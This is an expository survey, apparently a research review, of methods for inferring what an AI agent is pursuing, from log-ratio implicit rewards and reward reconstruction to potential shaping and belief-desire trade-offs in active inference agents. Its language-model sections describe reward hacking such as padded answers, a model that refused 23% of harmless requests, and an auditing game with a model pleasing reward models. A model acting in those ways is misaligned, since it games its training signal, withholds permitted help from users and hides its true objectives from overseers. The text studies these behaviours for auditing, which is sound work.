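Implicit rewards did better than explicit ones in one case, when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. But implicit rewards from models trained on mathematics did little better than guessing on mathematics problems from another source. An inspector should probably compute log ratios for answers that the trained model itself produces, and for several wordings of each, before concluding anything from their sign.

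Another of Razin and colleagues' experiments illustrates the gap between log ratios and behaviour. They trained models to prefer correct routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to its start. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99% of test pairs, yet the models never produced a correct route. Training had raised the probability of correct routes relative to incorrect ones, but from such a low level that they remained extremely unlikely. Log ratios can therefore reveal what training favoured even when it never appears in the model's behaviour.

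### Rebuilding a reward from sampled answers

An inspector who can query two models but not see their probabilities can estimate the log ratio from samples. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *IR³* to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Their method shows a network five answers to the same prompt and trains it to pick out the one answer from the reward-trained model, with the other four coming from the earlier model. The scores that do this best are the log ratios plus a constant for each prompt.

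Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. The researchers also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 rated the new models' answers better than the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would be an even split.

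A reconstructed reward is still a neural network that nobody can read, so Beigi and colleagues analysed it with a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that contributed unusually large amounts to the reward of answers already labelled as hacking. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features in four groups: needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

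This is much closer to a readable objective than a list of tokens is, because each feature has a sign and a size. There is also evidence that the features affect behaviour. In another case, a model had become too cautious and refused 23% of harmless requests. Retraining it with a penalty on the suspect features reduced this to 8%, and it still refused about 90% of harmful requests.

The method's main weakness as a way to discover objectives is that it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking in question, so an inspector must already know what the problem looks like. Once someone has noticed that a model pads its answers, the method can explain why by identifying the responsible features, but it is less likely to reveal a form of hacking that nobody has thought of.

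Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to recover a reward without such examples. They trained four small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier and a penalty for drift. For each model, they then collected 20,000 pairs of completions, each with one from before training and one from after, and looked for a reward that ranked the later completion higher. They gave extra weight to *failures*, the pairs that the current estimate of the reward ranked wrongly or almost equally, whereas standard methods treat all pairs alike.

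They measured how well a recovered reward separated the preferred completions from the others, and how far its scores were from the true reward's. In the table, a separation of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A distance of 0 would mean the recovered reward matched the true one.

| Method, tested on the largest model | Separation | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (maximum entropy) | 0.885 | 0.709 |
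| Extra weight on failures that the method found itself | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

In the paper's own results, the version that separated the completions best was further from the true reward than the standard method, although the text describes that version as the most faithful. One possible explanation for the larger error is that the completions from before and after training differed in more than toxicity, for example in style or length. A method that concentrates on difficult pairs may pick up these other differences, which help it tell the models apart but were not part of the reward.

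An inspector can't compute the last column of this table without the true reward. Going by separation alone, they would choose the least faithful of the three rewards. The most faithful one used toxicity labels, which required knowing what the reward was about. The recovered rewards were still useful for training. Training a fresh model on a failure-aware reward reduced its rate of toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the true one.

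### What training changed and what the model pursues

As with the diffusion planners, whatever the two models have in common cancels out of the log ratio, and for a language model this may include a large part of its values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how models balance honesty against kindness, for example when a friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five. They inferred the balance from the models' choices among phrases such as "not amazing", using psychologists' mathematical model of polite speech in people. They then followed eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training methods. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. But the starting model and the text it had learned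 from seemed to affect the final balance more than either the feedback or the method did, and a comparison with the starting model would remove that influence.

A change in a model's probabilities does not always reflect a goal. In the auditing game, fine-tuning made "chocolate" more likely because the model had learned a claim about what reward models prefer. The word would become more likely both in a model that adds chocolate to recipes to please a reward model and in one that believes the claim without acting on it. An auditor could tell the two apart by asking each for recipes in which chocolate would be out of place and checking whether it includes chocolate anyway.

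## Telling final goals from intermediate steps

It is hard to tell an agent's goals from a learned prior because a state can score highly as either a *final goal* or an *intermediate goal*. An intermediate goal is a step the agent would skip if it could, as when a language model adds chocolate to recipes to please a reward model. This is why the contour plots of the 2021 mountain-car agent showed several attractive regions. High scores for intermediate steps help the agent reach its final goal, but they can mislead a person trying to work out what that goal is.

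### What intermediate goals do for an agent

Torresan and colleagues measured the benefit on their three-by-three grid. They varied the strength of the preference and the number of goals, which gave four groups of ten agents. A *hard* preference puts nearly all its probability on one square, while a *soft* one spreads it according to each square's distance from the target. Each agent trained for 200 episodes of five steps.

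Intermediate goals helped with both hard and soft preferences. Agents with hard intermediate goals did best, while those with soft ones took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after episode 17. Without intermediate goals, soft preferences did slightly better than hard ones, but the success rate for both fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes.

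Torresan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the goal term, which measures how far a plan's predicted outcomes diverge from the agent's preference. If the preference gives the goal corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01, a familiar plan that reaches the corner in four steps passes through three squares with a divergence of 4.6 nats each. The corner adds 0.1, for a total of about 13.9. For a plan the agent has never tried, all nine squares may seem equally likely at every step. The divergence is then only 1.9 nats per step, or 7.6 in total, so the goal term favours the unfamiliar plan over the one that works. If each step instead has a hard target, with a probability of 0.92 on the square the working plan reaches at that step, that plan's total falls to about 0.3.

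Hard intermediate goals limit what the agents learn about the grid and also make their preferences harder to interpret. The agent prefers each square on the chosen route, at that square's time step, as strongly as it prefers the corner at the last step. It also avoids the five other routes to the corner, although the designer had no reason to care which route it took.

### Potential shaping

Torresan and colleagues compare intermediate goals to *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. If these rewards are badly chosen, the learner can end up pursuing them instead of the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards its destination but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

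Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra rewards that are safe. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for every step from *s* to *s′*

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor and the potential is zero where an episode ends. This is *potential shaping*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides about the paper, shows how it cures the circling. Suppose that every step costs 1 and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then bring a net gain of 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. With a potential that rises by 3 per step, going back costs an extra 3, so the bonus cancels.

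The same cancellation happens along any trajectory, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. A trajectory of *n* steps has the shaped return

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^n\, \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

At the end of an episode, only the potential of the starting state is left, which the agent's choices can't affect. The value of every action in a state *s* likewise falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the agent choose badly in some environment, unless one assumes more about the task.

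A three-room example shows how much reward shaping can hide. A robot starts in a hall, where it can try a locked door or go to a lift. From the lift it can go to an office, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the original reward and two shaped versions. One uses potentials of 0 for the hall and 1 for the lift. The other uses the rooms' values under the best policy as potentials, which are 0.9 for the hall and 1 for the lift.

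| Move | Original reward | Potential at the lift only | Potential equal to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: try the locked door | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Hall to lift | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lift: wait | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Lift to hall | 0 | −1 | −0.19 |
| Lift to office | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the only positive reward is for reaching the lift, and the office appears to be worth nothing. Yet the direct route has a return of 0.9 under both this reward and the original. If the robot goes to the lift and waits there forever, its return is 0 under both, because the small penalties for waiting eventually cancel out the bonus.

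Now suppose someone unlocks the hall door, which leads straight to the office, so that one transition changes. Using the door earns 1 at once, while going by the lift earns 0.9, so the robot should stop using the lift. The shaped reward leads to the same choice, since it is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 for the new move. But a reader who mistook the lift for the goal would expect the robot to keep going there.

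The last column shows why a value function is useful as a potential. Every correct move earns 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward, so the robot can find the best move by looking one step ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaping potential makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates come from that potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states lead to reward. A poor guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change what the agent should do.

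A learned prior doesn't automatically have this guarantee. Noel and colleagues' agent adds up 1 − *U* over all the steps it simulates, so it gets credit for being in a promising situation as well as for moving to a better one. This isn't potential shaping, and in some tasks it could make the agent linger on the way to the goal. The effect is probably harmless in mountain car, where the flag scores higher than anything before it.

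### What the data cannot reveal

An inspector who doesn't have the reward function must infer it from data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function would be undetectable from each kind of data, however much of it the inspector collected. They assume that the inspector knows how the environment works, since otherwise a change in the agent's desires could also be offset by a change in its beliefs, leaving its behaviour the same.

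| Data | Changes to the reward that leave no trace |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Recordings of that expert | The same changes, and any change to rewards that the expert can't reach |
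| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to rewards for impossible moves |

Moving reward between outcomes means, for example, replacing a reward of 1 for either side of a fair coin with a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. The average reward is the same, so behaviour stays the same while the coin is fair, but it can change if the odds do.

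Mistakes and noise make an agent's goals easier to infer. A perfect expert shows only which action is best, and a judge who never errs shows only which of two trajectories is better. When either sometimes chooses the worse option, the mistakes also show how much worse it is.

The last row is the most encouraging. Every whole trajectory in the three-room building starts in the hall and has the same return under the original reward as under the shaped reward, which adds a potential at the lift. But a judge can also compare the single step from hall to lift with the step from lift to office. The second step is better under the original reward, by 1 to 0, and the first is better under the shaped reward, by 0.9 to 0. The comparison can therefore distinguish the two rewards if people judge a fragment only by the reward within it. If they also give credit for progress, as seems likely, their answers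 will reflect a potential that they have added themselves.

Later work confirms how much freedom remains when the inspector has only behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula for every reward that explains a given policy π, when the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Leaving out the time index, it is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s')\right]$$

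The inspector can choose almost any values ν for the states, and the formula gives a reward that fits the behaviour. Methods for inferring rewards choose among these candidates differently, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so two methods can attribute different goals to the same agent. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones.

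Assuming that rewards depend only on the state narrows the choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. The condition is that potential shaping can turn one such reward into another only if the potential is the same in every state. The four-square corridor meets it. From square 1 the robot can stay or move to square 2, so the two squares must have the same potential, or the added reward would depend on the move. The same argument applies to squares 1 and 3 and to squares 2 and 4, so all four potentials are equal. However, the assumption excludes rewards like the shaped ones in the table without any evidence that the agent lacks them.

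An inspector who has the agent's values can tell final goals from intermediate steps much more easily. Skalse and colleagues show that knowing the value of every action in every state rules out potential shaping, leaving uncertain only how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes. In a deterministic task, the reward for a step is the value before it minus the discounted value after it. In the corridor, where the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the first step's reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 and the second's is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The third step's reward is 1 because nothing follows it, so the charger is rewarded and the intermediate squares are not.

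The same subtraction should work on *U* along recorded drives, since Noel and colleagues trained it on Bellman targets. The inspector would need to know the discount factor and that episodes end at the flag. If *U*'s outputs were off by up to 0.05, the calculation would produce false rewards of at most 0.1, compared with a reward of about 1 at the flag. This would be a better way to look for the final goal than searching the contour plot for attractive regions, although it works only for situations the agent has learned about.

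### Watching the agent in several environments

An inspector who has no access to the agent's values can learn things from a second environment that more data from the first would not reveal. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward whenever a second environment allows kinds of comparison that the first does not. In one of their examples, two small grids have the same reward but different layouts. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first grid also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. Someone who learned the reward only in the second grid could therefore fail in the first.

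Larian and colleagues built a program that selects environments with complementary information, then selects feedback within them. On six-by-six grids, it needed demonstrations from only about four environments. The resulting reward led to the best possible behaviour in every environment held back for testing. However, the method assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward, which an inspector does not.

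In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that doesn't know the reward and chooses the environment for each new demonstration based on what is still uncertain. They tested it on 100 random mazes, each with three possible goals. After 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100 demonstrations.

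The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Villin and colleagues modelled an expert that acts at random when no action is better than another. In an open maze with every goal blocked, it wandered evenly, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. The same test would show whether the robot values the lift itself or only as a way to the office. If the robot still prefers the lift after someone closes the office for good, the lift has some value of its own. The inspector would have to give the robot time to relearn, because it could keep going to the lift out of habit while its learned prior still ranks the lift highly.

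Villin and colleagues also tested how well rewards carry over to new environments. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then measured its largest loss of return across 1,000 unseen environments. The loss was 0.24 when the learner stayed in one environment, 0.20 when it took ten varied environments in turn, and 0.13 when it chose among the ten from the start. Choosing environments better cannot remove all the error, because some environments depend on parts of the reward that none of the ten reveals. The tests were small, with at most 49 states, and the learner was given the expert's degree of randomness.

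### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave proposed a remedy for inspectors who already have a learned reward function but can't make sense of it. An inspector could train an agent on the reward and watch what it does, but training is expensive, and bad behaviour might be the fault of the training rather than the reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, instead search among equivalent rewards for the one that is easiest to read, and then plot it:

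$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \sim r} J(\hat r)$$

Here *r̂* ~ *r* means that the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, and *J* is lower for simpler rewards. A program searches for the potential that minimises *J*, representing the potential as either a table or a small neural network. It needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works however that function is implemented. All the candidate rewards have the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor, so choosing the most readable one doesn't make predictions less accurate.

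Jenner and Gleave used two kinds of cost function. The *sparsity* cost is the average size of the reward over many moves, so it favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The *smoothness* cost is the average change in reward from one move to the next. Each also has a version that uses logarithms to reduce the influence of large values.

Measuring sparsity this way can mislead in a very small environment. In the three-room table, the sizes of the rewards add up to 1 in the original and 2 in the version that favours the lift, so the search would correctly prefer the original. But they add up to only 0.38 in the version based on values, so the search would prefer that to both. An inspector who plotted it would see a few penalties for mistakes and no goal. A larger environment has many more possible mistakes, so the penalties add up to more than a single reward at the goal. Jenner and Gleave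 advise inspectors to try several cost functions and compare the results, since no single one captures everything that makes a reward readable.

Jenner and Gleave first tested their search on ten-by-ten grids. The "Goal" reward was 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it with potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The disguised rewards were hard to read, but the search recovered something close to the original from each.

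The "Path" reward is a more demanding test because the agent is rewarded for following a particular diagonal route to the goal. The route is part of what the designer wants, so a method that kept only the reward on the last square would get this wrong. The search recovered a reward similar to the original, with the path still visible. The search can therefore distinguish a route that is valuable in itself from one that only leads to something valuable, at least when the reward contains no errors.

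Mountain car has too many possible moves to plot, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during successful drives. For two simple potentials, the search with logarithmic costs recovered the original reward, apart from a constant. For a more complicated potential, it still simplified the curve considerably.

They then tried rewards that a network had learned from simulated comparisons between parts of drives. One set of comparisons followed the true reward, and another followed a version shaped by the optimal value function, to imitate people who give credit for progress. The search made the plots much simpler, especially for the shaped version, though they remained noisy. Sparsity worked better than smoothness for these learned rewards.

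The method did poorly on learned rewards in the grids. It made the goal somewhat easier to see in rewards learned from comparisons, but the plots were still hard to understand. Rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward, and no potential could bring them close to it. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true one. A plot that stays messy after the search may therefore be an accurate picture of a faulty reward. An inspector can learn from such a plot that something is wrong, but not what the agent will do.

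Jenner and Gleave judged readability by looking at the plots and did not test whether other people could use them to predict behaviour. They also point out that equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. An agent trained on the messier reward may never find the best policy, and it will then behave differently from what a plot of the tidier reward suggests.

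## How beliefs and curiosity also shape what the agent does

Two agents with the same goal prior could still act differently, because they may have different beliefs about how the world works and reward themselves differently for learning more. Even if an inspector has separated an agent's final goals from its intermediate steps and knows its goal prior exactly, how much of the agent's behaviour the inspector can explain depends on whether its beliefs and its reward for learning can also be read.

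### The case for inspection

*Active Inference*, the 2026 proposal for profiling agency in AI systems, argues that beliefs also shape what an agent does. It starts from the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of action. Someone turns on the light to get to the fridge because they want to eat and believe that the fridge is in the kitchen. The want and the belief together cause the action, so naming both explains why the person did it.

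The agents in the paper store their beliefs separately from their goal prior, and an observer can read the numbers at every stage from belief to action. The paper argues that odd behaviour can't come from a fault in the decision rule, which always minimises expected free energy, so the observer should look for a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a mistaken assumption in the model. The method comes from computational psychiatry, where researchers build agents that reproduce a patient's symptoms and then look for the settings that cause them.

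The paper's example is another T-maze with an informative cue, in which one arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock. An agent that enters an arm can't leave, and keeps observing whatever it found there, so an agent that wants cheese should visit the cue first. An agent might instead enter an arm at once because it prefers to see the same observation twice in a row, or because it has made a mistake in inference or learning. These two agents behave the same way, but anyone who can read their stored preferences and beliefs can tell them apart.

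This is an advantage over a neural network trained from end to end, which has no labelled place for either. However, the experiment in the paper doesn't test it, because nobody tries to diagnose an agent's behaviour. The experiment measures *empowerment*, the amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry into its next observation. This rises from 1 bit at the start to 1.58 bits after the cue, and falls to 0 in either arm. The claim about the decision rule also holds only for an agent that finds the best plan. The mountain-car agent of Noel and colleagues scores a sample of plans, so it could act badly just because the sample contained no good one.

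### Exchanging beliefs and desires

A deeper objection is that the same behaviour can come from different pairs of beliefs and desires. Rosas and colleagues give a recipe for exchanging one for the other. In its simplest form, if outcome *i* of an action has probability *p* and value *u*, the new probabilities and values are

$$p_i' = \frac{(1+u_i)\,p_i}{\sum_j (1+u_j)\,p_j}, \qquad u_i' = \frac{u_i}{1+u_i}$$

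When values are zero or more, good outcomes become more probable and their values shrink to compensate. An action that was worth *x* on average is now worth *x*/(1 + *x*). This rises with *x*, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Decision theorists call this exchange between probability and value a *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation*.

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.4, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. A's new probability of success is 2 × 0.8 / (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2), or about 0.89. The table also includes a sure payment, which the first agent values at 0.6.

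| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of success with A | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Believed chance of success with B | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Value of success | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of A | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Value of the sure payment | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Expected value of B | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Both agents prefer A to B, as would any agents that want success and agree on which action is more likely to bring it. The sure payment is a harder test because it shows how much risk an agent will accept. Both agents rank it between A and B, and they would also agree about a sure payment of any other size. The second agent values success at 1.3 times the payment, compared with 1.7 times for the first, but it is more optimistic, which exactly makes up the difference. An inspector who read only their desires would see that the second agent cares less about success, but not why the two agents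 still make the same choices.

Abram Demski's 2018 essay *probability is real and value is complex* describes a traveller who must choose between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The worlds are equally likely, so the traveller goes left. Demski then rotates the probabilities and values by 30 degrees, on a graph with probability on one axis and probability times value on the other. The traveller now believes that choosing left makes it about 75% likely that right was the better path. An inspector would probably call this a delusion and expect it to affect the choice, but the traveller still goes left.

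The problem is more general than this recipe. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) mentions a reading of a classic theorem according to which, for any reward function and any set of choices, some prior beliefs make those choices optimal. So knowing that an active inference agent is rational given its model tells us little unless something else fixes its beliefs.

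Whether the exchange is a deep fact or a mathematical trick depends partly on how one sets up decision theory. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that Jeffrey and Bolker assign probability and desirability to the same propositions, whereas Leonard Savage's better-known 1954 framework separates states of the world, acts and outcomes. Demski concedes that Savage's axioms make the rotation impossible, but thinks ruling it out that way is cheating.

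Economists face the same choice when they infer beliefs from bets. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), they traditionally get a unique answer by assuming that money is worth the same in every state of the world. Suppose someone will pay at most 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Under that assumption, they believe the chance of rain is 90%. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to them when it rains, they believe the chance is only 75%.

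Access to the agent's internals answers the objection when the program handles beliefs and desires separately. In the T-maze agent, one set of numbers produces forecasts and another scores them, so an inspector can look up whether the agent's forecast of success is 0.80 or 0.89. The inspector can also test whether each set is labelled correctly. New information should change beliefs but not desires, so only the beliefs should change after a run of unexpected failures. An inspector who sees only behaviour could assume that a well-trained agent's beliefs match the true frequencies, which would identify the first agent in the table if A really succeeds 80% of the time. That assumption is least reliable when the agent behaves oddly, because a false belief could be the cause.

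Access to an agent's internals helps much less when a single learned quantity combines beliefs and preferences. Noel and colleagues' network *U* gives a slow car near the flag a poor score because the engine is too weak to finish the climb. That score reflects a fact about the world rather than a dislike of that place. *U* also changes with experience, so the test would classify much of this "prior" as belief. In a large network without labelled parts, the inspector first has to find which parts forecast outcomes and which score them.

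### Two places to put the reward

How easily one can separate an agent's goals from its forecasts also depends on where the designer put the reward. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to turn a model that only predicts into one that also chooses actions.

Control as inference adds a separate variable to the model to represent success, as Levine's coin tosses do. The agent assumes it has succeeded and infers which actions it must have taken. The rest of the model still describes how states follow one another and what observations they produce.

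Active inference biases the model's own distribution over observations towards rewarding ones, without adding a variable. The model then "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled", as Millidge and colleagues put it. Nearly every sample from the corridor robot's biased model would show the robot at the charger, so an inspector could not tell from the samples alone whether the robot expected to reach it or was only meant to.

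Control as inference is therefore easier to inspect in principle, because removing the success variable leaves an unbiased forecast. The difference is smaller in practice, because a working active inference agent also needs unbiased forecasts to compare with the biased distribution, and the T-maze agent stores its preferences separately. This is why *Active Inference* can credit the framework with keeping beliefs and desires apart, while Millidge and colleagues say it blurs the boundary between them. Anyone inspecting an active inference agent has to know whether they are looking at the unbiased forecasts or the biased distribution.

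Even a distribution labelled "prior" may not contain a goal. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries obtain information-seeking behaviour by adding "epistemic priors" to the model. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that one can instead write the objective as the ordinary predictive model plus explicit corrections. Some of these corrections produce information seeking, and another turns inference into planning. In three grid worlds, agents with all the corrections did better than agents that lacked either kind. The second form seems easier to inspect because it separates curiosity's contribution from the goal.

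Control as inference gives up directed exploration in exchange for its clean separation. Millidge and colleagues show that active inference includes expected information gain because it puts the preference in the prior. If the preference is in the likelihood instead, meaning the probability of an observation given a state, the information gain disappears. Agents based on control as inference therefore explore only by acting at random. When they can't observe the state directly, their objective also favours places where observations are unambiguous, whether or not the reward function rewards clarity, so knowing their reward function perfectly would not fully explain their behaviour either.

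### When curiosity outweighs the goal

An active inference agent adds information, measured in nats, to reward, measured in whatever units the designer chose. Dividing the total by β, the number that sets how strongly the goal prior favours reward, gives a score in units of reward:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r \mid a\,\right] + \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(a)$$

Here *I*(*a*) is the information the agent expects to gain from action *a*. Doubling β halves the influence of curiosity without changing the goal.

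In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) point out that the core theory doesn't specify this exchange rate, and prove that a poor rate can harm the agent in two opposite ways.

An agent can be too curious. Suppose that one door leads to a room with a reward of 1, while another leads with equal probability to one of two rooms, each with a reward of 0.5. The agent knows all this, so it has nothing useful to learn. But it can't predict which room it will see behind the second door, and the usual information term for that door is 0.69 nats. The second door therefore scores 1.19 with β = 1, which beats the first door's score of 1, but only 0.85 with β = 2. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this term can make an agent lose reward at a steady rate forever, even if it knows the environment's dynamics and rewards exactly. In another of their examples, the agent prefers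 a worse action because it leads to many distinct observations. Nothing in these agents' goal priors favours variety, though an onlooker might conclude from their behaviour that they value it.

In the other case, the agent isn't curious enough. It may underestimate the best action after bad luck on the first few tries. The likely error shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, but the information gain shrinks faster, in proportion to the number of tries. After 100 tries, the error is about a tenth of its original size and the information gain is a hundredth. The bonus soon becomes too small to offset the error, and an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may never try the best one again. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a four-state problem where the probability of this is at least 1 in 24. Choosing actions partly at random prevents the agent from getting stuck, but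 it then keeps taking bad actions at a steady rate.

No fixed weighting of information gain against reward solves this problem. The proposed remedy is to use the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of the agent's future values and a slowly growing factor. The agent's average loss per step then falls towards zero. With a fixed reward, the calibrated agent has no better guarantee than methods that count visits. But when someone chooses new goals in response to the agent's data, it has an advantage over methods that estimate uncertainty separately for each goal, because information gain doesn't depend on the goal.

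Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study the exchange rate for an agent that chooses experiments one at a time, both to learn and to get good results. They prove guarantees for learning and performance as long as the weight *w* on information satisfies

$$w \;\ge\; \min_x \frac{\text{expected cost of } x}{\text{expected information from } x}$$

where *x* ranges over the available experiments. If the best ratio comes from an experiment that costs 2 and yields 0.5 nats, the weight has to be at least 4. A larger weight isn't free, because the number of steps that guarantees a given level of accuracy grows in proportion to it.

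The right weight on curiosity changes as the agent learns. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes a schedule that raises the weight when useful information is scarce relative to what it takes to get it, and lowers it as the agent becomes certain enough. The same agent with the same prior could investigate something at one time and ignore it later. An inspector would need to know the schedule as well as the current weight.

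What the agent does also depends on what it is curious about. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) tested an agent that had to discover a rule, and removed its information-seeking terms one by one. Curiosity about the parameters of its model was enough to eliminate many implausible rules, but curiosity about which model was right became important once only a few candidates remained. When the agent was curious only about hidden states, two rules were still equally plausible after 32 trials.

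An inspector can sometimes ignore curiosity altogether. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) discusses agents whose models contain only linear relationships and bell-curve noise of constant size. Such an agent learns the same amount from every action, so information gain can't affect its choice. If the noise depends on the state, information gain can affect the choice, but the goal may still outweigh it. In one example, the pull towards an informative cue is 1.72 nats and the goal's pull away from it is 4.49 nats, so the agent would have to weight information about 2.6 times as heavily for the two to balance.

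### The world model, the weight on information and the horizon

Curiosity can serve the agent's goal. The T-maze agent should look at the cue because it wants cheese. Economists define the *value of information* as the reward a decision maker would give up to resolve some uncertainty. An ideal planner needs no separate curiosity term to account for this value, because it already works out what it might observe, how it would respond and how much more reward it would get.

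Wei explains that the standard expected free energy leaves out this step. It evaluates plans as if the agent would not update its beliefs along the way, then adds a bonus for information. Wei proves that the bonus can partly make up for the omission, provided the designer scales the reward to outweigh information. Otherwise the agent may become "distracted". Some newer agents do work out how they would respond to future observations but keep the bonus. Information then counts twice, once for the reward it brings and once for its own sake, so curiosity is partly a final goal.

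A version of the T-maze shows how much an agent's behavior can change while its goal prior stays the same. Suppose that, under the prior, cheese scores 3 nats above the cue's observations and the shock scores 1 nat below them, and that only the cue provides information. An arm is then worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 nat per step on average. The next table gives total scores for five agents with this prior.

| Agent | Cue first | Arm first | Choice |
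|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 0.69 | 1 | Arm |
| Looks one step ahead, double weight on information | 1.39 | 1 | Cue |
| Looks two steps ahead, with fixed plans | 1.69 | 2 | Arm |
| Looks two steps ahead and plans to use the cue, no weight on information | 3 | 2 | Cue |
| Same as the previous agent, but believes the cue is random | 1 | 2 | Arm |

The third agent undervalues the cue. Knowing where the cheese is would raise the second step's average score from 1 to 3, so the information is worth 2, but the bonus is only 0.69. The agent in *Active Inference* looks just one step ahead and does visit the cue. The agent here would also visit the cue if it disliked the shock as much as it likes the cheese.

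To predict any row of this table, an inspector would need to know, besides the agent's prior, its world model, the weight it gives to information, its planning horizon, and whether its plans allow for what it might learn. The world model becomes more important as the horizon grows. In Wei's worst-case bounds, doubling the horizon doubles the maximum loss from a given reward error but quadruples the maximum loss from a given model error. Real losses may be much smaller, but an agent with a good prior can still go badly wrong if it plans far ahead with an inaccurate world model.

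A world model can also look sound because it omits a distinction the agent needs. Kandemir and Çelikok describe agents that learn which situations to treat as the same by predicting the labels they themselves assign. Such an agent may merge two situations that call for different actions. The merged label is easy to predict, and the agent then never collects data that would expose the mistake. An inspector would find accurate predictions and a sensible goal, and would discover the missing distinction only by comparing the model with the real environment.

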